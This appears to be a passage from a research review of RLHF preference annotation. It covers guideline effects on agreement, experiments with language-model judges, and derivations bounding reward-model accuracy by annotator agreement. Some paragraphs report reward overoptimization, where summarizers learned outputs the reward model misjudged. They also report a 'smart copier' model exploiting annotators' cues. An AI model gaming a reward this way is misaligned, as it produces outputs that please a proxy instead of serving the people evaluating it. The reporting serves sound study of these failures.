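The additions to the instructions that helped most told people how to decide the cases they were judging. A general definition or a longer description helped much less. Preference guidelines can also tell people how to decide when criteria conflict, but not when two responses are nearly equal in quality. That problem does not arise with a checklist question about the number of hotel reviews.

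Published agreement rates also make a gain like the one for hate speech unlikely, since none of the large preference campaigns had chance-corrected agreement near 0.78, even when researchers independently applied their own criteria. A smaller gain is plausible. If annotators disagreed on 27 percent of pairs, unclear or unranked criteria caused a third of those disagreements, and better guidelines removed roughly 77 percent of that third, as detailed criteria did for disagreement about hate speech, agreement would rise from 73 to about 80 percent. If such criteria caused only a tenth of the disagreements, agreement would rise to about 75 percent, and detecting that difference with separate groups would take about 7,500 doubly labelled pairs in each. The gain therefore depends heavily on the share of disagreements that such criteria cause, which nobody has measured in a preference campaign.

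Hate speech also differs from preferences in that one rule can settle more items. A single sentence about slurs, for example, might decide dozens of posts in a sample. A preference dataset contains requests for poems, medical advice and computer code, and a rule that settles one may be irrelevant to the others. Checklists for individual prompts avoid this problem but take more work to write. The *InFoBench* experts wrote an average of 4.5 questions per instruction, and a second expert checked them. At that rate, a dataset the size of Stiennon's, with 65,000 comparisons, would need almost 300,000 questions if every comparison had its own prompt. Stiennon's dataset had fewer prompts than comparisons, but the work would still be considerable. The low accuracy with Gemini's checklists suggests that having a model write them can make the labels worse.

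Whether higher agreement is desirable depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe. They recommend that researchers explicitly choose one, because a dataset that does neither has no clear use. Their detailed guidelines raised agreement under the prescriptive approach. Under the descriptive approach, they argue that a measure such as Fleiss' kappa can at best show how subjective the task is and is not a reliable indicator of label quality.

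Some preference campaigns are meant to collect annotators' own intuitions, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes others as treating annotators as an extension of the researchers. It cites the InstructGPT researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and Stiennon and colleagues, who defined a good summary "according to our judgments". The hate-speech result is encouraging for such campaigns, because annotators set aside their own views when they had enough guidance to replace them. In Bai's campaign, similar guidelines might have raised agreement only by replacing the intuitions that the researchers wanted to collect.

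## Experiments that gave language-model judges different instructions

Testing longer guidelines on people means recruiting comparable groups and collecting thousands of judgments. With a language-model judge, the same test only requires editing the prompt. A researcher can run one judge over the same pairs of outputs under ten sets of instructions, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. As a result, researchers have run controlled experiments on models that nobody appears to have run on people.

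These experiments can measure how often two judges agree with each other or how often a judge agrees with people, and instructions can raise one without the other. A rule to pick the longer response, for example, would make judges agree with each other but not necessarily with people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a model's label as a proxy for a person's. The label's usefulness for training depends on how well it matches people's labels and how its biases affect the model that learns from it.

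### A short and a detailed preamble

Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether a model's labels could replace human ones in training. Their main judge was PaLM 2 Large, from Google's leading family of models in 2023. Its prompt began with either a short preamble, which essentially asked which response was better, or a detailed one, which resembled the rating instructions that human annotators typically receive. Some prompts also contained labelled examples, or asked the model to explain its reasoning before choosing. Because models tend to favour one position, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

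The human labels came from Stiennon's summaries and from the two tasks in Bai's campaign, with 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons for each task. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge and the human annotator chose the same output.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
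| Short preamble and reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed preamble and reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Short preamble and two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed preamble and two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

Used alone, the detailed preamble changed agreement with people by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. At these sample sizes, the two smaller differences could easily be noise. The best prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness both used the short preamble. Adding eight examples to the detailed preamble lowered agreement on summaries to 69.8 percent. The judge's size mattered far more than its instructions. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on 62.7 percent of summaries, and the largest matched them on 78.0 percent.

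Lee and colleagues suggest that summarization gained more because it is the more complex task. The difference may also come from how the labels were made. Stiennon's annotators worked from six written criteria, so a prompt resembling their instructions probably gave the model some information about the standard behind their choices. Bai's annotators relied largely on their own intuitions, so there was less of a written standard to include in a prompt.

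The reasoning prompts for summaries complicate the comparison because they asked the model to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, the four ratings Stiennon's team had used to evaluate finished summaries. The short preamble with this request did as well as the detailed preamble alone. One sentence naming the right criteria may therefore help about as much as a page of instructions, although the reasoning itself may also have helped.

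Lee and colleagues compare their best result on summaries, 78 percent agreement, with the 73 to 77 percent in Stiennon's campaign. But they kept only the pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, and these are easier than the pairs used for the human figures.

### One overall score or separate criteria

More recent judges also respond unevenly to detail. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with several versions of the rubrics for two tasks, scoring school essays and judging the *InFoBench* responses, the latter either with an overall score or with the checklists. The researchers changed only the models' rubrics and took the human ratings from existing datasets.

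They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two judges order the same items. It is 1 if the judges put every pair of items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.54 means the judges order about 77 percent of pairs the same way.

| Instructions for the *InFoBench* responses | GPT-4o and people | Llama and people | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
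| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 | 0.752 |
| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.724 |
| Checklist, each question in a separate prompt | 0.464 | 0.445 | 0.674 |
| Checklist, all questions in one prompt | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.193 |
| Checklist, separate prompts with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.662 |

Both models agreed least with people when they answered the whole checklist in one prompt, where their answers leaned heavily towards "yes". Asking each question separately removed most of the problem, but the checklist still did no better than the overall score. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first two use people's overall scores as the reference and the others use people's checklist answers. When GPT-4o's checklist results were compared with people's overall scores, τ was 0.474, below the 0.536 for its own overall scores. The researchers suggest that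 counting every "yes" equally may be at fault, since people give some requirements more weight than others.

Adding three examples to the overall score increased both models' agreement with people, though not by a statistically significant amount, and slightly reduced their agreement with each other. A researcher who looked only at agreement between the two models would have rejected the version with examples, even though it matched people better.

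For essays, the researchers tested separate prompts with and without three example essays and some background on how the original graders had worked. Adding this material raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice in a persuasive essay from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. Both changes were statistically significant. Cutting the examples in an overall rubric from the full set (10 to 18) to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.437 to 0.387 on the persuasive essay but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on an essay about a set text.

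Examples also had mixed effects in tests of *Autorubric*, a software framework for judging with rubrics (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). Adding five graded answers as examples raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, from 78.0 to 80.7 percent on 819 decisions about chemistry students' answers, correcting 54 decisions and making 32 wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, removing the examples lowered Gemini's score by 0.6 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano by 2.7 points, but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 2.1 points. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each version only once, and a model wrote the reference labels for the conversations, so that result is weak evidence about agreement with people.

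### Adding rubric scores to a direct verdict

Rubrics helped more clearly in *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025), where a model used them to check answers to research questions. A model wrote up to eight rubric items for each question, drawing on survey articles by specialists. An item might be whether the answer describes a particular limitation or cites a particular paper. Experts, nearly all doctoral students, then chose the better of two answers.

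The basic judge received the question and both answers, without a rubric, and chose the better answer. It did this twice, once with the answers in each order. For the improved judge, a model also scored how well each answer covered each rubric item, from 0 to 4. An answer's total was the sum of these scores plus 4 points for each time the basic judge chose it, and the answer with the higher total won.

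With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the gap between model-human agreement and agreement among the experts narrowed from 12.7 to 9.6 points. This gain came from a separate calculation, since the instructions for the direct comparison did not change.

Judging by the formula, the gain may have come from breaking ties. If the basic judge picks the same answer in both orders, that answer leads by 8 points, and the rubric can reverse the verdict only if the other answer covers the items much better. If the judge's pick changes with the order, each answer gets 4 points and the rubric alone decides. Yifei and colleagues scored such split verdicts as half right, so a rubric that only broke those ties, and did so correctly more than half the time, would have raised agreement.

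The experts also rated how well the answers covered the rubric items. If they did so before choosing between the answers, the items may have influenced their preferences and made the rubric look more useful than it would be for experts who had never seen it. The model rated an item as completely covered 26.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.3 percent for the experts.

### The same policy in different words

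A judge's verdict may depend on how a rule is phrased as well as on what it requires. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by having a judge label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The judge assessed single records instead of comparing them, but the experiment separates wording from meaning more carefully than the other experiments do.

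A model rewrote the policy in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as changing sentence structure, swapping synonyms, or moving exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people checked a rewrite on six points, including how much it prohibited and who had to prove what, and it passed only if all three agreed that nothing had changed. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

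A model's verdicts can vary even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers ran each original prompt three times. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between these runs from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. The difference is the change attributable to wording.

| Judge | Changes on an identical rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient policy |
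|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Weng and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that the judges react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. The lenient policy changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. The largest effect of a rewrite that kept the meaning was 10.4 percentage points, for changes to sentence structure with Gemini 3 Flash. Still, an effect of 3 to 8 points from wording alone is larger than any effect of the detailed preamble in Google's experiment.

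GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale model among the five, changed its verdicts no more often after a policy rewrite than on a rerun with the same policy. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31 percent of its changed verdicts were on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. Many of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs, since rewriting the policy did not raise the model's overall rate of change.

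A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. In one example, an agent refuses a plainly illegal request, and the judge calls this unsafe on all three runs. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changes the verdict to safe. The researchers count this change as a failure, and it does show that the judge was sensitive to irrelevant wording, but the second verdict looks better.

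### What agreement between models shows

Some agreement rates between models are much higher than any from a large human preference campaign. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied *TaP*, a method of generating preference data, to Chinese. To check the labels, they had three doctoral students and six language models, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V2.5, judge 300 pairs of responses.

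| Who is compared | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 77–80% | 78% |
| A person and a model | 74–90% | 83% |
| Two models | 90–96% | 93% |

Jin and colleagues take the agreement figures for people and models as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. The models did match people slightly more often than people matched each other, as they would if the models made fewer careless mistakes. But the agreement between models is too high for fewer mistakes to be the whole explanation.

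The models agreed with each other on 93 percent of pairs, about five points more than a rough calculation predicts from their agreement with people. The calculation assumes that each pair has one better response and that everyone's errors are independent. People who agree with each other 78 percent of the time would then be right about 88 percent of the time. A model that agreed with them on 83 percent of pairs would be right about 94 percent of the time, and two such models would agree on 88 percent of pairs. The extra agreement could come from errors that the models share, or from leanings that they share and people do not. With only 300 pairs, sampling error could also account for part of the gap.

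The models may have been trained on much of the same text, including text written by other models, and could have picked up the same preference for a certain length or layout. Jin and colleagues did not test this. The procedure also favoured the models. The models scored each response on relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the researchers averaged the four scores with equal weights over both orders of presentation. The students chose A, B or a tie, with no fixed weights for the criteria.

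Agreement between models is also lower on other tasks. In Rao and Callison-Burch's evaluation, two models applied the same yes/no criteria to AI-written research reports and agreed on 78.5 percent of decisions, with a kappa of 0.53. In Weng's study, pairs of safety judges agreed on 63 to 88 percent of verdicts. When a rewrite changed verdicts, the affected records mostly differed from judge to judge, so each model seems to have its own weakness to changes in wording.

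### What carries over to guidelines for people

All these experiments used human labels that already existed or that people gave without following the models' instructions. The experiments therefore test whether an instruction helps a model match choices people made without it. A rule that would have changed people's choices can look harmful in these tests. For example, if annotators tended to favour fuller summaries, a judge told to put accuracy first would match their labels less often, even if the same rule would have made the annotators more consistent.

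Some results depend on how models process a prompt and should not guide anyone who writes instructions for people. Models drift towards "yes" when they answer a whole checklist at once, but the *InFoBench* experts agreed more with the checklist than without it. The effect of adding examples changed direction from one model to the next. A model also receives every word of its instructions on every pair, while people may skip parts of theirs. Google's detailed preamble produced only a small gain, but people might gain more, because a model may already have learned from its training text what a good summary is, and a new annotator may not know.

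The content of a rubric is more likely to carry over to human annotators. In *ResearchQA*, criteria drawn from specialists' surveys helped predict which answer other specialists would choose, which is a reason to try similar criteria with them. A researcher could also use models to narrow down drafts of a guideline by giving several versions to judges from different developers, comparing their choices with a few hundred careful human labels, and keeping two or three versions for a trial with people. Agreement among the judges should not be the basis for choosing which versions to keep.

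## What an agreement rate implies for reward-model accuracy

Researchers score a reward model by how often it picks the output that a person picked, and they score two annotators against each other in the same way. The annotators' agreement rate is a lower bound on the accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach against those labels. If annotators agree on 73 percent of pairs, the ceiling is at least 73 percent and may be ten points higher. Two recent papers present their results as if the agreement rate were the ceiling.

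### The ceiling against a single label

Suppose nine annotators in ten prefer output A to output B. Two annotators picked at random agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A reward model that always picks A matches a random annotator 90 percent of the time. The model does better than a second annotator because it never gives the minority answer.

In general, let *q* be the share of annotators who pick the more popular option on an item. No predictor can match a fresh label, meaning one more annotator's answer, more than *q* of the time. Averaged over all items, the expected agreement *A* and the ceiling *C* are

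$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[q^2 + (1-q)^2\big], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[q]$$

The relation between them is easier to see with the popular option's lead, *d* = 2*q* − 1, which is 0 when annotators split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. Replacing *q* with (1 + *d*)/2 gives

$$A = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}$$

Because *d* lies between 0 and 1, *d*² is never larger than *d*, so *A* cannot exceed *C*. The square of an average is also never larger than the average of the squares, so 𝔼[*d*] is at most the square root of 𝔼[*d*²], which equals 2*A* − 1. Together these give

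$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if the lead *d* is 0 or 1 on every item, meaning annotators either split evenly or agree unanimously. Agreement and the best possible accuracy are then both 50 percent on the evenly split items and 100 percent on the unanimous ones. For a given agreement rate, the ceiling is highest when *d* is the same on every item. An agreement rate of 73 percent therefore puts the ceiling between 73 and 84 percent, and a rate of 63 percent puts it between 63 and 75.5 percent.

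The derivation assumes two options, no ties, and a reward model that has no information about which annotator gave each label. If one annotator likes short answers and another likes long ones, a model with that information could exceed *C*.

The 63 percent from Bai and colleagues measures agreement between annotators and researchers, who may hold different standards. On each pair, let *d*ₐ and *d*ᵣ be the leads of the same output among annotators and among researchers, negative where most of the group prefers the other output. The agreement rate between the groups is then (1 + 𝔼[*d*ₐ*d*ᵣ])/2. Since no lead is larger than 1, this rate can't exceed the ceiling against annotators' labels, so 63 percent is still a lower limit on that ceiling. The upper limit of 75.5 percent, however, applies only if researchers and annotators answer like members of one group. If the annotators were unanimous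 on every pair and the researchers applied different standards, the two groups could agree 63 percent of the time while a reward model matched the annotators every time.

### Using extra votes to locate the ceiling

An 11-point range is too wide to tell whether a reward model with 73 percent accuracy can still improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, which narrows the range.

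If all pairs are equally noisy and researchers answer like annotators, an agreement rate of 72 percent means that each person picks the more popular option 83 percent of the time. A majority of three picks it 92 percent of the time and so matches a researcher on 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 = 78 percent of pairs. Agreement would also be 72 percent if 44 percent of pairs were unanimous and the other 56 percent were coin flips. In that case, the majority label would match a researcher on only 72 percent of pairs, because a majority of three coin flips is as random as one flip. The observed 77 percent is much closer to the first case.

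The result also allows a narrower estimate of the ceiling. The majority of three annotators has a lead of (3*d* − *d*³)/2, so its agreement with a fresh label is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[d^2] - \mathbb{E}[d^4]}{4}$$

The 72 percent agreement rate gives 𝔼[*d*²] = 0.44, and the 77 percent rate for the majority label then gives 𝔼[*d*⁴] = 0.24. With these two averages, the ceiling must be between about 80 and 82 percent, compared with 72 to 83 percent from the agreement rate alone. The two published rates have no margins of error, and the estimate is sensitive to errors in them. If the true rate for the majority label were 75 percent, the lower end of the range would drop to 76 percent.

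The calculation can separate the two cases only because the researcher supplies a fourth vote. On any item, two annotators agree with probability 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*), and three are unanimous with probability 1 − 3*q*(1 − *q*). With three votes per item, the share of unanimous items must therefore be (3*A* − 1)/2 for any mix of easy and hard items. With four votes, an item can also split two to two, and the two cases give different results.

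| Votes on an item | All pairs equally noisy | Unanimous pairs and coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes: 3–0 | 58% | 58% |
| Three votes: 2–1 | 42% | 42% |
| Four votes: 4–0 | 48% | 51% |
| Four votes: 3–1 | 40% | 28% |
| Four votes: 2–2 | 12% | 21% |

Both columns assume 72 percent agreement. They differ most clearly in the share of 3–1 splits, which is (1 − 𝔼[*d*⁴])/2. With 200 pairs, the standard error of that share is about 3.5 points, so 800 judgments, four per pair, would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. Real data will probably fall between them, in which case four votes per pair narrow the range for the ceiling, as they did for Stiennon's data, but don't fix it exactly.

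*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports that experts were unanimous on 57.8 percent of pairs. At their agreement rate of 71.4 percent, the formula predicts 57.1 percent. Pairs with more than three labels might explain the small difference. Three votes per pair would produce this close match for any mix of clear and ambiguous pairs, so the match doesn't show how many pairs were truly too close to call.

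### The ceiling against a majority label

Many test sets use the majority label of several annotators. A majority is less noisy than a single vote, so this raises the ceiling on reward-model accuracy, unless annotators are equally likely to choose either output in every disputed pair. Because of that case, the agreement rate is still the lowest the ceiling can be.

| Agreement between annotators | Ceiling, one label | Ceiling, majority of three | Ceiling, majority of five |
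|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63–75.5% | 63–85% | 63–90% |
| 66.9% | 67–79% | 67–89% | 67–93% |
| 71.4% | 71–83% | 71–92% | 71–96% |
| 73% | 73–84% | 73–93% | 73–97% |
| 84% | 84–91% | 84–98% | 84–99% |

The human rate to compare with a reward model's accuracy also changes. If each test label is the majority vote of three annotators, the fair comparison is how often a fourth annotator matches that label. With 71.4 percent agreement between annotators, the fourth would match it between 71 and 78 percent of the time.

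Researchers sometimes care more about whether a model picks the better output than whether it matches human judgments. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats a model's accuracy against aggregated human labels as a lower bound on its accuracy against the true answer. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of pairs, the majority label is right on 92 percent, and their errors are independent. The model then matches the majority label on only 84 percent of pairs, because the test counts the model's correct choices as wrong wherever the label is mistaken.

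Reward models learn from annotators, however, so their errors are probably related to the annotators' errors. If a reward model learned to favor answers with dead links, as Bai's annotators did, it would be more accurate on labels from those annotators, and its measured accuracy could exceed its true accuracy.

### Claims that human agreement is an upper bound

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4 percent agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. In its best system, a trained model writes scoring criteria for each query and a second model applies them. This system chose the report that experts preferred in 65.68 percent of held-out pairs. The researchers conclude that it has closed most of the gap to the upper bound, and that the remaining error comes largely from ambiguous pairs rather than from limits of the model.

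The test labels are majority votes of at least three experts. With three votes, the ceiling on accuracy could be from 71 to 92 percent. If every disputed pair is a coin flip, the researchers are right, and about 29 of the system's 34 points of error are unavoidable. If all pairs are equally noisy, only about 8 of those points are unavoidable, and the system could improve a lot. A fourth vote on a few hundred pairs would distinguish between these cases. The held-out set is also small, at about a tenth of the 5,651 pairs, so the system's 65.68 percent accuracy has a standard error of 2 points.

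Yifei and colleagues make a similar claim for *ResearchQA*. They describe the 84 percent agreement between their experts as an upper bound on how well a language-model judge can agree with people. The judge that combined direct verdicts with rubric scores reached 74 percent, and the direct judge reached 71. Experts could choose either answer, a tie or "both bad", and the judges predicted the option with the most votes. Their accuracy covers only pairs where that option was one of the two answers. It leaves out pairs where a tie or "both bad" received the most votes, or where the two answers split the vote evenly, which makes the test easier than the full set of comparisons.

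The 84 percent could mean two things, depending on how it was calculated. If it is the rate at which two experts agree, the accuracy ceiling against a majority of three is between 84 and 98 percent. If it is the rate at which an expert matches a three-person majority that includes their own vote, two experts agree only 68 percent of the time, and the ceiling is between 68 and 90 percent. In that case, the judge that scored 74 percent might already match the majority as often as another expert would. The sample is small either way. Natural language processing, the field with the most data, had 68 usable labels, and a rate of 84 percent on 68 labels has a standard error of more than 4 points.

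Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, set out to refute such claims, which they found in journal articles, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. They simulated two annotators who label items as positive or negative. Each item has one feature, *x*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each annotator says "positive" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so labels for items with *x* near zero are almost random. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the training labels.

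Over 100 repetitions, the annotators had an average kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had an average kappa of about 0.35 with each annotator. The formulas above predict 0.17 and 0.35 for this setup, which correspond to 59 percent agreement between annotators and a ceiling of 67.5 percent for the model. The model effectively reached that ceiling, about nine points above the agreement rate, even though every label it learned from was a single noisy answer.

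Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder by giving the annotators different thresholds for saying "positive", varying how random their answers were, and hiding from the model a second feature that the annotators used. In some runs they also made the model's predictions random. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations, and in 26 of the 27 in which its predictions were not random. Different thresholds widened its margin, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell short mainly when it lacked an important feature and its predictions were also random.

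These simulations settle the logical point, but they are weaker evidence of how close real reward models come. The simulated annotators used one or two features, and the model had the right mathematical form. A reward model that has to judge the accuracy of a medical answer may lack the relevant knowledge, which is the hidden-feature problem on a much larger scale. Richie and colleagues accept that most earlier models fell below human agreement for this reason, and suggest that their shortfall helped the belief in a ceiling persist. Agreement and model accuracy were also correlated at 0.48 in their simulations, so a low agreement rate is still a reason to expect a lower score.

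### How close models have come

Stiennon's reward models learned only from comparisons of Reddit summaries. On summaries of news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter model matched annotators' choices 66.5 percent of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 62.4 percent. Two annotators agreed on 66.9 percent of the news comparisons. The larger model therefore predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a second annotator did. It may still have been well short of the highest accuracy any model could reach, which lies between 67 and 79 percent.

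The gains from scale also suggest that the reward models were below their accuracy ceiling, since a model near it would gain little from more data or parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on Reddit summaries by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8 points. To choose among reward models, the researchers used only the validation labels that annotators had given with high confidence. They set each annotator's threshold to give an expected 80 percent agreement with the researchers' own choices. If that expectation was right, the ceiling on those labels was at least 80 percent.

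A second test compared the reward models with people on summaries that annotators had improved with small edits. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1 percent of the time. The gap was much larger when the edit made the summary shorter, with people preferring the edited version 76.4 percent of the time and the model only 62.6 percent. The model was more biased towards length than people were, so some of its errors came from that bias rather than from the ordinary noise of human judgment.

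Accuracy on a fixed test set also does little to predict what happens when a language model trains against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with increasing pressure to score well on an early version of their reward model. People liked the summaries better at first, but under heavier pressure the summaries became worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The summarizers had learned to produce outputs that the reward model misjudged, and such outputs are rare in an ordinary test set.

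Bai's reward model did several points worse on the 320 comparisons that researchers also judged than on the full test set. Comparing researchers, annotators and a reward model on the same pairs can in principle show whether the model is more accurate than the people whose labels trained it. In an invented example, annotators and researchers agree on 63 percent of pairs, the model and annotators on 65 percent, and the model and researchers on 67 percent. If every pair has one better answer, all pairs are equally hard and errors are independent, these rates imply that annotators pick the better answer 74 percent of the time, researchers 77 percent and the model 81 percent. However, the model shares some of the annotators' errors, which inflates its agreement with them and makes these estimates less reliable.

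*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for following instructions, found judges that slightly exceeded the human agreement rate. The judges were prompted language models, not trained reward models. Sixteen screened annotators supplied four labels for each of 1,752 pairs of responses. Lyu and colleagues compared each label with the most common answer among the other three, and scored the judges against the same groups of three.

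Annotators matched the other three annotators 67.0 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reached 66.2 percent without help and 67.9 percent when its prompt included a response written by a person. It beat the human rate in six of the eleven types of task, including rewriting (75.4 against 69.9 percent), but fell well below it on checking facts (64.0 against 71.0). A composite of the best method for each type reached 69.4 percent, but the researchers chose those methods on the same pairs used to score it, which favours the composite. Each rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so Llama's lead of 0.9 points over the annotators may be due to chance. If the few ties are ignored, the highest rate a judge could reach in this test is between 67 and 84 percent.

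| Study | Best model | Human rate | What the human rate compares | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, news summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% | Two annotators | 67–79% |
| Lyu and colleagues, following instructions | 67.9%, composite 69.4% | 67.0% | One annotator and the most common answer of three others | 67–84% |
| Yifei and colleagues, research questions | 74% | 84% | Experts with each other | 84–98% if the 84% compares two experts |
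| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 65.7% | 71.4% | Two experts | 71–92% |

The ceilings for the last two rows assume majorities of three. In both rows, the human rate and the model's accuracy refer to different kinds of label, so the difference between them does not show how much the model could still improve. The two studies from 2025 and 2026 report lower accuracy relative to people than the two earlier ones, but they concern long, specialised texts, and the research-report pairs were chosen to be close. In Jin and colleagues' 2025 study, by contrast, language models matched people slightly more often than people matched each other.

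In the research-report study, training on human preferences improved accuracy. When asked to choose directly, GPT-5 matched the experts' majority label on 59.9 percent of pairs, and a smaller model with 30 billion parameters did so on 54.5 percent. A fixed set of general criteria written by people did no better than guessing, at 48.8 percent. After training, the smaller model wrote criteria that raised accuracy to 65.7 percent. This gain shows that some of the disagreement between untrained models and the experts came from a pattern a model could learn, not from noise in the human labels. More training data might reveal more of that pattern.

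### What better guidelines would do to the ceiling

Suppose new guidelines raise agreement between annotators from 73 to 77 percent. The range of possible ceilings on reward-model accuracy then rises from 73–84 percent to 77–87 percent. Because these ranges overlap, whether the ceiling itself rises depends on which pairs the guidelines changed.

| How agreement rises from 73 to 77 percent | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
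|---|---|---|
| All disputed pairs were coin flips, and a new rule makes annotators unanimous on some of them | 73% | 77% |
| All pairs were equally noisy, and annotators become a little more consistent on each | 84% | 87% |
| All pairs were equally noisy, and a new rule settles 54 percent of them and turns the rest into coin flips | 84% | 77% |

The last row is an extreme case, but a milder version is plausible. If annotators follow a guideline to ignore formatting, they may agree more often on pairs that differ in accuracy. On pairs that differ only in formatting, they no longer have the slight preference that formatting gave them for one response. Agreement can then rise while the labels become harder to predict on average.

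A reward model's measured accuracy can also rise without any improvement in the model. Suppose all pairs are equally noisy and the model picks the popular option on 80 percent of them. Scored against one annotator's label per pair, it gets 70.3 percent when annotators agree 73 percent of the time, and 72.0 percent when they agree 77 percent of the time. If a team rewrites its guidelines, trains a new reward model and sees a gain of two points, the gain may therefore come from cleaner test labels. Scoring the old and new models on the same test set would remove this effect. If the new guidelines changed which answer is popular, though, the result would depend on which guidelines the test labels followed.

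More consistent training labels should help the reward model too, but probably not by much at this scale. In simple models of label noise, the information in each label is proportional to *d*², so raising agreement from 73 to 77 percent is equivalent to adding about 17 percent more labels. At Stiennon's rate of 1.1 points for each doubling of the data, that would raise the reward model's accuracy by about a quarter of a point.

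Collecting more votes on the test set may raise the accuracy ceiling more than rewriting the instructions. If annotators agree 73 percent of the time and all pairs are equally noisy, replacing single labels with a majority of three raises the ceiling from 84 to 93 percent. If annotators instead split evenly on the disputed pairs, extra votes don't help, but a rule about which criteria take priority might settle some of them. A pilot with four votes on each of a few hundred pairs would indicate which case applies.

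## Whether labels that agree more are better labels

A reward model that reaches its accuracy ceiling predicts annotators' choices as well as any model could, but it has learned to recognise good outputs only if the annotators recognised them. An agreement rate measures reliability, which is how consistently independent judgments match, but not validity, which is how well those judgments capture the quality the researchers care about. Annotators can agree because they all notice which answer is better or because they all rely on the same quick cue. In OpenAI's 2019 campaign, such a cue may have shaped what the trained model wrote.

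### The model that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human choices among summaries, and it became what they call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles, although nothing in the training method required copying. It copied selectively, opening 28 percent of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post but almost never doing so when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "so".

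Annotators from the same company then compared its summaries with others on 1,024 posts and 1,024 articles. The table shows how often a majority of three annotators preferred the first of each pair.

| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model over human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text over human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Copying model over a model trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
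| Copying model over first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

On Reddit, annotators almost always preferred the first three sentences of a post to the summary its own writer had composed.

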